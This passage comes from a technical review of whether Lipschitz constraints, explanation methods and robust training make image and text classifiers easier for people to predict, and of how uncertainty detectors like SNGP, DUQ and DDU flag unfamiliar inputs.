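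In another case, the researchers predicted an unwanted behaviour themselves. They examined a classifier of toxic comments that its developers had trained to be less biased about identity groups. The sparse layer's word lists suggested that the classifier treated words for these groups as evidence that a comment was harmless. To test this, the researchers added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the classifier had labelled correctly. This flipped 74% of the labels with the sparse layer and 62% with the original dense layer. The simpler approximation had therefore helped them predict the original model, even though the bias was much less apparent from the dense layer's features.

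People could also recognize the cause of some errors after the fact. Wong and colleagues selected photographs that the image classifier had mislabelled because of a single feature. Participants said a picture of this feature matched the photograph in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. They saw only mislabelled photographs, so the test does not show whether they could have distinguished them from correctly labelled ones.

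### How little explanations add on their own

Many of these experiments gave participants an explanation, so part of their success could come from the explanation instead of the model. Hase and Bansal measured how much explanations help when the model stays the same. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples of a neural network's output before each of two rounds of predictions. They saw explanations only before the second round.

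The study covered five kinds of explanation: LIME, simple rules, similar known cases, the smallest edits that would flip the output, and a combination of methods. Before seeing any explanation, students predicted the network's output correctly 63% of the time for film reviews and 71% for income records. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20. Showing similar known cases raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10 points, with an interval of 1 to 18.

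Those were the only two clear gains among 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the usual statistical test by chance even if no explanation had any effect. LIME added 1 point on film reviews, and combining several explanations added less than 1 point on income records. But most of the intervals extended about 10 points on either side of the estimate, so the study could have missed moderate gains.

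LIME's results fit the idea that a linear explanation works only where the model is close to linear, though Hase and Bansal did not measure this. In one test, the network rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. An edited version replaced three words, including "bittersweet" with "teary", and the network rated it negative. LIME had given all three original words weights below 0.04, so people could not tell from its linear formula that changing them would matter. Of the 13 responses people gave after seeing an explanation of some kind, only 7 were correct. Near-linearity training is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but nobody in the study saw a network trained that way.

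People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them, so satisfaction surveys are a weak substitute for testing their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no clear relationship between a student's rating of an explanation and the accuracy of their next prediction. In the experiment by Dervovic and colleagues, participants did much better with the clipped model, but when asked which model was easier to use, they most often answered neither. Thirteen preferred the clipped model and one preferred the logistic regression.

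Showing people examples of a model's errors may help them predict it more than giving them a better explanation of its successes. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023), 46 people with data-science experience predicted how a small neural network would sort Boston homes into three price classes. The network used five features, whose names the researchers hid. Each person saw explanations from either LIME or SHAP, another method that estimates each feature's contribution. People predicted the network about equally well with both, and adding explanations of misclassified and counterfactual examples improved their predictions. Every participant saw some explanation, so the study didn't measure how well people would predict without one. SHAP's explanations were harder to understand for homes near the boundary between two classes,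 where the classifier's margin is small.

Simulation tests from 2025 and 2026 have mostly compared explanations rather than models that differ in smoothness or linearity. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) measured how often people could use an explanation based on parts of a bird to tell which species an image classifier had chosen. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had people and language models predict a model's behavior before and after seeing that model's explanations of itself. A search of recent preprints found no replication of the experiments by Slack, Dervovic, Plumb or Wong and their colleagues.

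The baseline problem persists in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025). The study used 20 texts from each of two datasets, and the texts were chosen so that every classifier was right on 80% to 90% of them. Participants who gave the correct label every time would therefore have scored 80% to 90% without learning anything about the classifier. Participants did label the texts before seeing any explanation, which gives some indication of how much they already knew.

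### The missing test of a Lipschitz bound

Searches of machine-learning preprints found no experiment in which people predict the behavior of the same network with and without spectral normalization or another Lipschitz bound. One may still exist, for example in a psychology or human–computer interaction journal. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues covers the theory of Lipschitz continuity, its estimation, training methods and certified robustness, none of which requires human participants.

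For images, Plumb and colleagues used a smoothness penalty that acts much like a local Lipschitz constraint. On handwritten digits, it reduced their measure of how much explanations vary between nearby inputs from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99%. However, they judged the resulting saliency maps by eye, and their user study tested only the network that predicted house prices.

The experiment by Slack and colleagues would be easy to adapt. Researchers could train two small networks of the same design, one with spectral normalization and one without, and give participants the same worksheet for both. Calculating the original output would take the same number of operations for each network, so any benefit from normalization should appear mainly when a feature changes and people have to predict the new output without redoing the arithmetic.

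The result would depend largely on which changes researchers chose. A balanced selection like the one Slack and colleagues used would hide any benefit from rarer flips, so researchers would also need a random selection. Suppose that 20% of realistic changes flip the ordinary network's label and 5% flip the bounded network's. Someone who always answered "no change" would score 80% on the ordinary network and 95% on the bounded one. That 15-point difference would be a real gain in predictability, but it would not mean that anyone understood the bounded network better. To measure understanding, researchers would have to check whether participants beat those scores, and in particular whether they could identify the few changes that flip the bounded network's label.

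The comparison would also be fairer if the two networks had the same accuracy. If the bounded network made more mistakes, people who answered with the correct label would match its output less often, which could hide a benefit of the bound. Researchers could also ask people to predict the score as well as the label, since a Lipschitz constraint limits the score directly. They would then need to compare each person's error with the error from always guessing the network's average score, because a flatter network produces smaller errors even for people who know only that average.

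## Whether people agree with Lipschitz and robust image classifiers

There is no direct test of whether a Lipschitz bound helps people predict a network, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of whether networks agree with people. Some compare the parts of an image that affect a network's score with the parts people consider important, and others compare the network's labels with people's. Agreement matters because a person who knows nothing about a classifier will probably expect it to answer as they would.

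### Gradients that point toward the other class

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, make the strongest case for Lipschitz networks. They combined orthogonal layers and GroupSort with a training loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one set of points onto another with the least total movement. For two classes, the network returns a single score f(x), which should be positive for one class and negative for the other. Training minimizes

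(average f over the negative class) − (average f over the positive class) + λ · average of max(0, m − y · f(x))

where y is +1 for images of the positive class and −1 for the rest. The first two terms push the average scores of the two classes apart. The third penalizes any image whose score is on the wrong side of zero, or on the right side by less than m. An unconstrained network could widen the gap between the averages forever by multiplying all its scores. A 1-Lipschitz network can't, because the scores of two images may differ by no more than the distance between the images.

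This limit determines the gradient's direction. Suppose optimal transport pairs a positive image x with a negative image z at a distance of 5. Their scores can differ by at most 5, and Serrurier and colleagues show that in the best possible network they differ by exactly 5. The score must then fall by exactly 1 per unit of distance along the straight line from x to z, because a slower fall on one stretch would require a faster one elsewhere, which the constraint forbids. The gradient of a 1-Lipschitz function has length at most 1, so the slope along the line can be 1 only if the gradient lies along the line. If x scores 2 and z scores −3, moving x 2 units toward z, against the gradient, brings the score to zero, where the label changes.

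The ideal network has a bounded slope and an exactly linear output along that line. The score of 2 is also the exact distance to the nearest change of label, whereas a certified radius is normally only a lower bound on that distance. The proof assumes that the two classes don't overlap, that m is small enough, and that training finds the true optimum, which real training only approximates.

The trained networks behaved somewhat like the ideal one. When the researchers moved images along the gradient, a handwritten 0 turned into a 5, and faces changed in the features that the classifier was supposed to detect, such as an open mouth. A cat changed mainly in eye colour and nose size, which suggests that the classifier relied on those features. The pictures were less clear for ImageNet. Serrurier and colleagues think this may be because it is hard to define a transport plan for each pair of its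 1,000 classes.

They also compared saliency maps from these networks with maps from ordinary ones. In the table below, map fidelity is the correlation between the importance a map gives to a set of pixels and how much the score falls when noise replaces them. Higher map fidelity is better, unlike neighbourhood fidelity. Map stability is the rank correlation between the maps of two nearby images.

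| Images | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Fidelity, ordinary | Stability, 1-Lipschitz | Stability, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Faces (moustache or not) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks did better in every row of the table, though only slightly in fidelity for cats and dogs. Most other explanation methods also scored higher on them. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using a late layer of the network, was an exception and scored slightly higher on the ordinary ImageNet network. Even the best correlations in the table are modest. The two kinds of network also differed in loss, activation and normalization, so the gains can't be credited to the Lipschitz constraint alone.

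The last comparison used ClickMe, a dataset in which people marked the regions they considered important in about 200,000 ImageNet photographs. The saliency maps of the 1-Lipschitz networks matched these regions more closely than the maps of any of the more than 100 other networks compared, including one trained specifically to match them.

Serrurier and colleagues suggest that this kind of match could make a model more predictable, but nobody in their study predicted an output. People marked the parts of the photographs that they themselves would look at. A network could also rely on the right part of a photograph and still classify it wrongly.

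### Whether clearer maps help people predict

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier's outputs. The study recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned each a classifier with two classes. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. They did this three times, with new examples each time. Some groups also saw saliency maps from one of six explanation methods alongside the examples. Nobody saw maps during the tests, so the maps could not reveal the answers. A control group saw maps that highlighted visually striking parts of the image and were unrelated to the classifier.

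The first classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't distinguish by shape. The third, an ImageNet classifier, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tests, the researchers chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the classifier's output, averaged over the three tests.

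| Classifier | No maps | Saliency maps | Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 85% | 83% |
| Foxes | 60% | 60% | 54% |

Grad-CAM clearly helped with the huskies, and saliency maps clearly helped with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes, and the irrelevant maps did not help with any of the three.

Colin and colleagues suggest an explanation for the fox result, which is that a map shows where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. If it highlights a fox's ear, a person still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to a pointed ear or a broad one. If the classifier relies on snow, knowing the location is enough. To check this explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions were more similar, and the foxes' regions were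 very similar under every method.

Even a sharper saliency map from a 1-Lipschitz network would only show which parts of an image matter to the classifier. The images that Serrurier and colleagues altered by following the gradient might tell people more, because they show how those parts would have to change for the classifier to choose another class. If a fox's ear became narrower as the image was altered toward the other class, a person could learn that the classifier responds to ear width. A test of this would need to show people such images and then have them predict the classifier's outputs.

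Higher map fidelity is also weak evidence that people will predict a network better. Colin and colleagues rated each method by how quickly the classifier's score fell as they removed the pixels the method ranked highest. Methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. But they compared methods on the same network, so their result does not rule out a benefit from changing the network.

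Only SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, clearly helped people with both the huskies and the leaves. Serrurier and colleagues found a more encouraging result for Lipschitz networks. On images of clothing and faces, their networks' plain saliency maps were already much closer to SmoothGrad maps than an ordinary network's were, though the two kinds of network hardly differed on ImageNet.

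Colin and colleagues tested only ordinary networks, but their method would suit a comparison with 1-Lipschitz networks. They released their data and software, and estimated that testing one explanation method costs about $50 per set of images.

Two later studies changed which examples people saw. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 people saw three blocks of 20 pictures and predicted whether a classifier would label each one as related to baseball. After each prediction, they learned the classifier's answer. From the second block on, participants in half the conditions also saw, with each picture, the four pictures closest to it according to the classifier's internal features.

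In the final block, people who saw these neighbours predicted 14.3 of the 20 outputs correctly, compared with 12.8 for people who did not. The classifier was right on 14 pictures in every block, so someone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. The people without neighbours recognized baseball correctly about 98% of the time, so they would have scored higher by giving their own answers than by guessing at the classifier's mistakes.

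Neighbours help because a classifier tends to label images alike when its features place them close together. Participants predicted better when more of the neighbours matched the label the classifier would give. But the neighbours also made people worse at judging what the pictures showed, with accuracy falling from 99% in the first block to 92% and 93% in the next two. Neighbours may therefore bring people's answers closer to the classifier's partly by leading people to misjudge the pictures.

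The other study, *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023), chose examples to correct each person's particular misunderstandings. Each of 100 participants saw 20 images with a classifier's labels and maps, then predicted its labels for 15 new images from four classes. Compared with an earlier way of choosing examples, the tailored examples raised participants' accuracy by 11.5 percentage points for road signs but made no clear difference overall for birds. On the six birds that the classifier got wrong, participants predicted its label 46% of the time with the tailored examples and 40% with the others, while random guessing would give 25%. People can therefore learn something about a classifier's errors from well-chosen examples, but participants still mispredicted more than half of these errors.

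### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Explanations would matter less if a classifier gave the labels that people expect. Adversarial training might help it do this, since it teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore. But people and classifiers agree on most ordinary photographs, which makes it hard to tell good classifiers apart. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte proposed a harder test in *Controversial stimuli* (2019). They searched for images to which two models gave different labels with high confidence, then asked people to label them. A person can't agree with both models, so every answer counts against at least one of them. Nobody needs to decide in advance which label is correct.

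In the first results, when the search set an adversarially trained (robust) model against an ordinary one, people tended to agree with the robust model. When the search set two robust models against each other, it often produced images in which people could recognize nothing. Such images show that models differ from people, but not where the boundary between two recognizable objects lies.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this problem by using an image generator, which keeps the results looking like objects. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of classes, they proceeded as follows:

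1. Assign one class to each classifier, for example "lion" to the first and "race car" to the second.
2. Generate a batch of images and measure how much probability each classifier gives to its assigned class.
3. Adjust the generator's inputs toward the images that score best on both counts, and repeat.
4. Run the search at least eight times and keep the three most strongly disputed images.

This gave 1,008 images across six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Sixty people each saw a share of the images, chose between the two classes for each one, and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each image.

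Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images built against it, where chance was 50%. People largely agreed with each other, and the majority choice of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a participant's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers stayed near 50% even when all ten people gave the same answer or when participants said they were certain.

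The four figures had to average 50% because, on every image, one classifier of the pair matches a given person's choice and the other doesn't. The experiment could still show whether one classifier stood out. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, with a realistic amount of disagreement among them, and that classifier matched 86% to 88% of the choices. The other three would then have averaged about 38%. In the real data, no classifier came close to standing out. When the researchers took confidence into account, two of the four corresponded weakly with people.

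Images built against other classifiers are a fairer test of a classifier's general agreement with people. The four classifiers matched between 65% and 72% of people's choices on these images. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. These classifiers averaged 67%, and the best reached 73%. Two people who saw the same image agreed 81% of the time. Among the 17, the classifiers that best resisted attacks did not clearly agree with people more often than the rest.

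The images came from a search for rare cases on which classifiers disagree, so these figures don't measure how often people and robust classifiers disagree about ordinary photographs. Even the 17 additional classifiers may share weaknesses with the four that the search targeted. Nobody searched in the same way for images on which people disagree, which would be much harder, so the comparison favours the human participants. The study also included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training had brought the classifiers closer to people or taken them further away. Robust networks do have something in common with people, though. Reznik and colleagues cite other work in which images altered to change a robust network's output also changed people's responses.

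No participant tried to predict a classifier's labels. At 67% agreement, a person who expected one of the 17 classifiers to agree with them about these images would be right about two-thirds of the time. Someone who had studied the classifier could do better. For example, if it labelled every image with a certain texture as a lion, a person could learn to predict "lion" even when they saw a race car. But what they learned might not apply to another classifier, because the 17 agreed with one another only about as often as they agreed with people.

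Adversarial training allows such disagreements because it acts only near the training images. Developers trained the four classifiers to keep their labels when no pixel value changed by more than 4/255 of the brightness scale. This training does not directly determine where the boundary between lions and race cars lies beyond that distance, and it provides no proven bound even within it. A standard set of attacks within the limit reduced the accuracy of the most robust of the four from 80% to 62%.

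A network with a proved Lipschitz bound would be stable around every image, including the generated ones. Reznik and colleagues did not test such networks, so we don't know whether people would agree with the networks' labels for the generated images. Within a certified radius, a label would stay the same whether or not people agreed with it.

### A Lipschitz classifier that compares images with examples

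In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) argue that a model should change its label only when the input has changed enough to alter a person's judgement. Their classifier stores one example image, or prototype, for each class and gives a new image the class of the nearest prototype. It measures distance between embeddings, which are short lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the images.

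The distances to the prototypes provide a margin within which the embedding can move without changing the label. Suppose an embedding lies 0.10 from the nearest prototype and 0.20 from the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving the embedding by a distance d increases the first distance by at most d and reduces the second by at most d, so the label cannot change until the embedding has moved at least (0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.05. If the embedding network has a Lipschitz constant of L, the image must move at least 0.05 / L, which is about 1.6 for L = 0.032, the target in the experiments.

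Khan and colleagues encourage a low L by adding random noise to each training image and penalizing the network if the embedding moves more than L times as far as the image. This requires much less computation than adversarial training but doesn't guarantee anything about changes outside the sample. Even within the sample, 25% of pairs exceeded the limit after training for handwritten digits and 95% for CIFAR-10, so the distance of 1.6 is a target rather than a certified radius.

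The constraint made the digit classifier much more robust. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the constrained classifier labelled about 53% of digits correctly, while the unconstrained ones labelled almost none correctly. The constraint also raised the average Euclidean distance needed to change a label from 1.57 to 2.93. Khan and colleagues conclude that the classifier changes its label only when the digit becomes difficult for a person to recognize.

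The researchers tested no participants, so that conclusion rests on their own judgement, and it seems too generous. The digits are white strokes on a black background. A change of 0.20 leaves a fully white stroke at a brightness of at least 0.8 and a black background at no more than 0.2, so most people could probably still read the digit. At that level of change, the classifier was wrong on almost half of the digits. Its label changes were closer to what a person would expect than those of the unconstrained classifiers, but still far from an exact match.

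Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, for colour photographs, people would generally still see the original class after the classifier had changed its label. With the constraint, the average distance needed to change a label stayed at 0.19 on CIFAR-10 and rose from 0.39 to 0.41 on small photographs from ImageNet, which is within the variation between training runs.

Prototypes are also of limited help in predicting the classifier because a person can look at all ten stored images but can't see the distances between embeddings. A photograph that looks most like the stored dog may be closest to the stored cat in the network's embedding space. The experiment by Glasgow and colleagues suggests that seeing an image's neighbours in that space would help a little, but someone would have to compute them for each new image.

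Khan and colleagues also cite a 2018 study that did involve people. In it, Ross and Doshi-Velez penalized the length of a network's gradient, which acts as a local Lipschitz constraint. Human raters found this network's wrong labels more plausible than those of networks with other defences. People may more easily foresee a mistake they could imagine making themselves, but they may also find it harder to spot once it has happened.

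### Pixel distance and perceived similarity

Much of the disagreement between people and these classifiers comes from the mismatch, described earlier, between distance in pixels and similarity as people see it. For example, an image might show a white line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels long, on a black background. Erasing the line changes 20 pixels by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of √20, or about 4.5. Moving it sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels by 1 each, 20 at its old position and 20 at its new one, for a distance of about 6.3. A person would notice that the line had gone but would hardly notice that it had moved. Yet a Lipschitz bound allows the score to change more when the line moves than when it disappears.

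The same mismatch affects the networks of Serrurier and colleagues. Their loss pairs images from two classes to minimize the average pixel distance, so an image's partner may not be the one that looks most like it. This may be another reason their altered ImageNet pictures were less convincing than their altered digits.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how often small pixel changes alter what people see. They attacked a highly robust CIFAR-10 classifier, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255 of the brightness scale, and collected the 2,629 test images out of 10,000 that it then got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered images. The researchers counted an image as still showing its original class if at least two of the four gave that label, or if one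 person gave it with high confidence.

By this rule, 1,902 of the images still showed their original class, so the classifier had changed its label when people largely would not have. The other 727 no longer clearly showed their original class. In about 280 of those (39%), most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the classifier. The study used few raters, all from the team, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere.

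These results show that a fixed pixel limit can be too strict and too loose at once. A classifier that kept its label on all 2,629 images would have met the usual definition of robustness, but it would have surprised people on the roughly 280 images where they now saw a different object. People would have predicted a less stable classifier better on those images.

As a remedy, Rosca and colleagues proposed comparing learned features instead of pixels. LPIPS, a measure of this kind, approximates people's ratings of similarity well. Colin and colleagues used it to compare the highlighted parts of the foxes. Khan and colleagues describe a prototype classifier by Voráček and Hein that gives guarantees in terms of LPIPS. On CIFAR-10, it labelled 80% of ordinary images correctly, and 40.5% of images were guaranteed to keep the correct label under any change up to a set LPIPS distance. People could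 use that guarantee more easily than one about pixels, because they can roughly judge whether two images look alike.

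## Detecting failures, by machine and by people

A person who can't predict a model's outputs may still be able to use it safely if they know when it is likely to be wrong. Software that checks each input can warn them, or they can rely on their own judgement. Many software detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, and Lipschitz constraints help determine whether the network's internal representations preserve that distance.

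### Feature collapse

Most classifiers turn an input into a list of numbers, its features, and then compute class scores from them in an output layer. A detector can raise a warning when a new input's features are far from those of the training examples. It will miss an unfamiliar input if the network gives that input the same features as a familiar one, a problem known as **feature collapse**.

Collapse happens because a classifier needs only the information that separates its classes. Suppose the training examples of one class lie near (−1, 0) and those of the other near (1, 0). A network can separate them with a single feature, h(x₁, x₂) = x₁. An input at (1, 50) is far from all the training data, but its feature is 1, the same as that of a typical example from the second class.

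Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrated this with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed on one of the classes. They also showed that training can encourage collapse when the output layer is a Gaussian process, which uses a table of similarities between training examples. Part of the training error falls as the table's determinant shrinks. For two examples with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², which is 0.75 when k is 0.5 and 0.02 when k is 0.99. A network that already fits the data can therefore lower its error further by moving features closer together.

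An upper Lipschitz bound doesn't prevent collapse. The function h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a function that gives every input the same features has a constant of 0, the lowest possible. Preventing collapse requires a lower bound as well:

L₁ · ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖h(u) − h(v)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖u − v‖

Here L₁ is greater than zero, and a function that satisfies both limits is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit keeps a slightly altered familiar input close to the original so that the detector doesn't raise a false alarm.

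*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) compared the two kinds of constraint on the half-moons problem described earlier. Penalizing only steep slopes did not improve the network's uncertainty estimates, but penalizing both steep and shallow slopes did.

### How skip connections supply the lower bound

Spectral normalization limits how far a layer can stretch distances, and skip connections let it limit shrinkage too. A block with a skip connection computes x + g(x). Suppose two inputs are a distance d apart and g has a Lipschitz constant of α, which is less than 1. The x part keeps the inputs d apart, and g can move them closer together or further apart by at most α · d. Their distance after the block is therefore between (1 − α) · d and (1 + α) · d. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic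 Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, give the result for n blocks in a row:

(1 − α)ⁿ · ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖h(u) − h(v)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ⁿ · ‖u − v‖

With ten blocks and an α of 0.1, the distance between two inputs' features stays between 0.35 and 2.6 times the distance between the inputs. With an α of 0.5, the limits are 0.001 and 58, which hardly rules out collapse.

The image networks in these experiments have even weaker guarantees. Liu and colleagues found that convolutional layers needed a looser limit to keep their accuracy, so they allowed norms of up to 6. Once α can exceed 1, the formula gives no lower bound. Liu and colleagues suspect that the imprecise control of convolutions described earlier contributes to the need for a looser limit, along with other components that rescale the signal. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that one such component, batch normalization, could stretch distances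 by a factor of up to about 12 per layer in trained networks, so they normalized those layers too.

Reducing the number of features also limits what any network can guarantee. Luo and colleagues show that a matrix with fewer rows than columns can have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and still erase some changes in the input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and the network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used turns it into 640 features. Any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs the same features. A lower bound can therefore hold only for a restricted set of inputs, such as realistic photographs. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that networks can roughly preserve distances even after a large reduction in the number of dimensions.

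### SNGP step by step

Liu and colleagues built their detector, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), around a rule for handling unfamiliar inputs. A classifier has learned nothing about such inputs, so they looked for the probabilities that would do best in the worst case. The answer is to trust the model as far as the input is likely to be familiar and otherwise to treat all classes as equally likely:

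probability of a class = q · (model's probability) + (1 − q) · (1 / number of classes)

Here q is the chance that the input comes from the same source as the training data. If a ten-class model assigns its answer a probability of 0.95 but q is 0.2, that probability should be lowered to 0.2 · 0.95 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.27.

An ordinary output layer doesn't follow this rule, because its confidence depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes. SNGP makes confidence depend on the distance from the training data as well:

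1. After each training step, apply spectral normalization to any hidden weight matrix whose norm exceeds the chosen limit.
2. Turn the features h into a longer list, Φ = √(2/D) · cos(b − Wh), where W and b are random and never change. For images, D is 1,024. Multiplying the lists for two inputs entry by entry and adding up the products gives approximately exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2), a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the features move apart.
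3. Compute each class's score as a weighted sum of the entries in Φ, and learn the weights by ordinary training.
4. In the last pass through the training data, add up p(1 − p) · ΦΦᵀ over all examples for each class, where p is the model's probability for that class. Add the identity matrix and invert the result to get a matrix Σ.
5. For a new input, compute the variance of each score, ΦᵀΣΦ. It is small if the training data included similar examples and large if they did not.
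6. Draw ten sets of scores with this variance around the scores from step 3, convert each set to probabilities, and average them.

In an exact Gaussian process with a single noise-free training example, the variance grows with the distance d from the example as 1 − exp(−d²). It is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2.

Liu and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on both clean photographs and ones degraded by noise, blur and other corruptions. If a network is 90% confident about a group of images and right on 80% of them, the gap for that group is 0.10. The researchers also tested how well each network's uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers and from CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like CIFAR-10 than the house numbers do. The detection score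 is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The chance score depends on the mix of images, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
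| Spectral normalization only | 96.0% | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9% | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 |
| DUQ | 94.7% | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.973 | 0.854 | 8.7 |
| Ten networks averaged | 96.6% | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 |

SNGP detected unfamiliar images better than ten networks averaged together and was almost as well calibrated on corrupted photographs, in about a sixth of the time. Spectral normalization alone greatly improved the detection of house numbers but made calibration slightly worse. In networks trained on CIFAR-100 instead, neither spectral normalization nor the Gaussian process improved detection by itself. The score for house numbers was 0.882 for the ordinary network, 0.879 with spectral normalization, 0.876 with the Gaussian process and 0.923 with both. The Lipschitz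 constraint is therefore most useful when the output layer uses the distances that the constraint preserves.

Liu and colleagues also tested SNGP on a chatbot task. They trained BERT to match requests to 150 services, then checked whether it could recognize requests that belonged to none of them. SNGP raised the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-scope request would look more uncertain than a randomly chosen valid one from 90% to 97%. Spectral normalization alone gave 92% and the Gaussian process alone 94%. This is weaker evidence for Lipschitz constraints, because the researchers normalized only one layer near the output. They didn't normalize the transformer layers because they judged that BERT's original training already preserved distances and that more constraint could harm its accuracy.

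Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a flaw in SNGP's use of a fixed number of random features. As the training set grows, the variance shrinks towards zero everywhere, including in regions with no training examples. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the data, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was very high after 1,000 examples, but after a million it was about as low there as next to the data. Their method, DUE, uses a Gaussian process with a small set of learned reference points, and its uncertainty stayed high in the gap.

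They also tested how well detectors could tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with and without a bi-Lipschitz constraint. One earlier Gaussian-process method ranked a random pair correctly 50% of the time without the constraint, no better than guessing, and 96% of the time with it. Another improved from 88% to 96%. The constrained detectors also used a different, more accurate network design, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain.

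### DUQ and DDU

The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) presents two other methods that, like SNGP, need only one network. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns a centre for each class in feature space. It assigns an input to the class with the nearest centre, and its uncertainty grows with the distance to that centre. To prevent collapse, it uses the two-sided gradient penalty that worked on the half-moons.

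The penalty makes DUQ hard to train. Liu and colleagues argue that it works poorly with skip connections, because pushing the slope of x + g(x) towards 1 can push g towards zero, leaving a block that can do nothing. In their CIFAR-10 tests, DUQ detected house numbers well but had the lowest clean accuracy and the worst calibration of the networks in their table. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a larger network failed to produce a reasonable classifier on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced the penalty.

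Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses spectral normalization and skip connections from the start. Engineers train the classifier as usual, then fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class. An input counts as unfamiliar if its features have low density under every distribution. In the 2022 comparison, which used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, DDU scored 89.6 out of 100 for detecting images of house numbers as unfamiliar. The repaired DUQ scored 88.7 and an ensemble of networks scored 82.9. DUQ's results also varied more, with a reported spread of 6.3 points compared with 1.6 for DDU.

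### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A person deciding whether to overrule a model needs to know whether its answer is wrong, and an unfamiliar input is an imperfect sign of error. SNGP still classified 75% of the corrupted photographs correctly. A detector that flagged exactly these corrupted photographs would detect corruption perfectly, but three-quarters of its warnings would be about correct answers. SNGP also misclassified about 4% of the ordinary test photographs, which a detector of unfamiliar images would be unlikely to flag.

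Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a detector can recognize unfamiliar data without taking the classifier into account, so they tested whether uncertainty rises as a model's performance falls. They tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and related methods first on corrupted photographs, then on the harder task of labelling every pixel of a street scene, with both corrupted images and more realistic changes of conditions in a driving simulator. The methods detected unfamiliar data well, but their uncertainty was a poor guide to performance when conditions changed. For some of the methods that prevent collapse, the strength of the constraint was only weakly related to how good their detection or calibration was, so tightening the constraint is not a reliable way to get better warnings.

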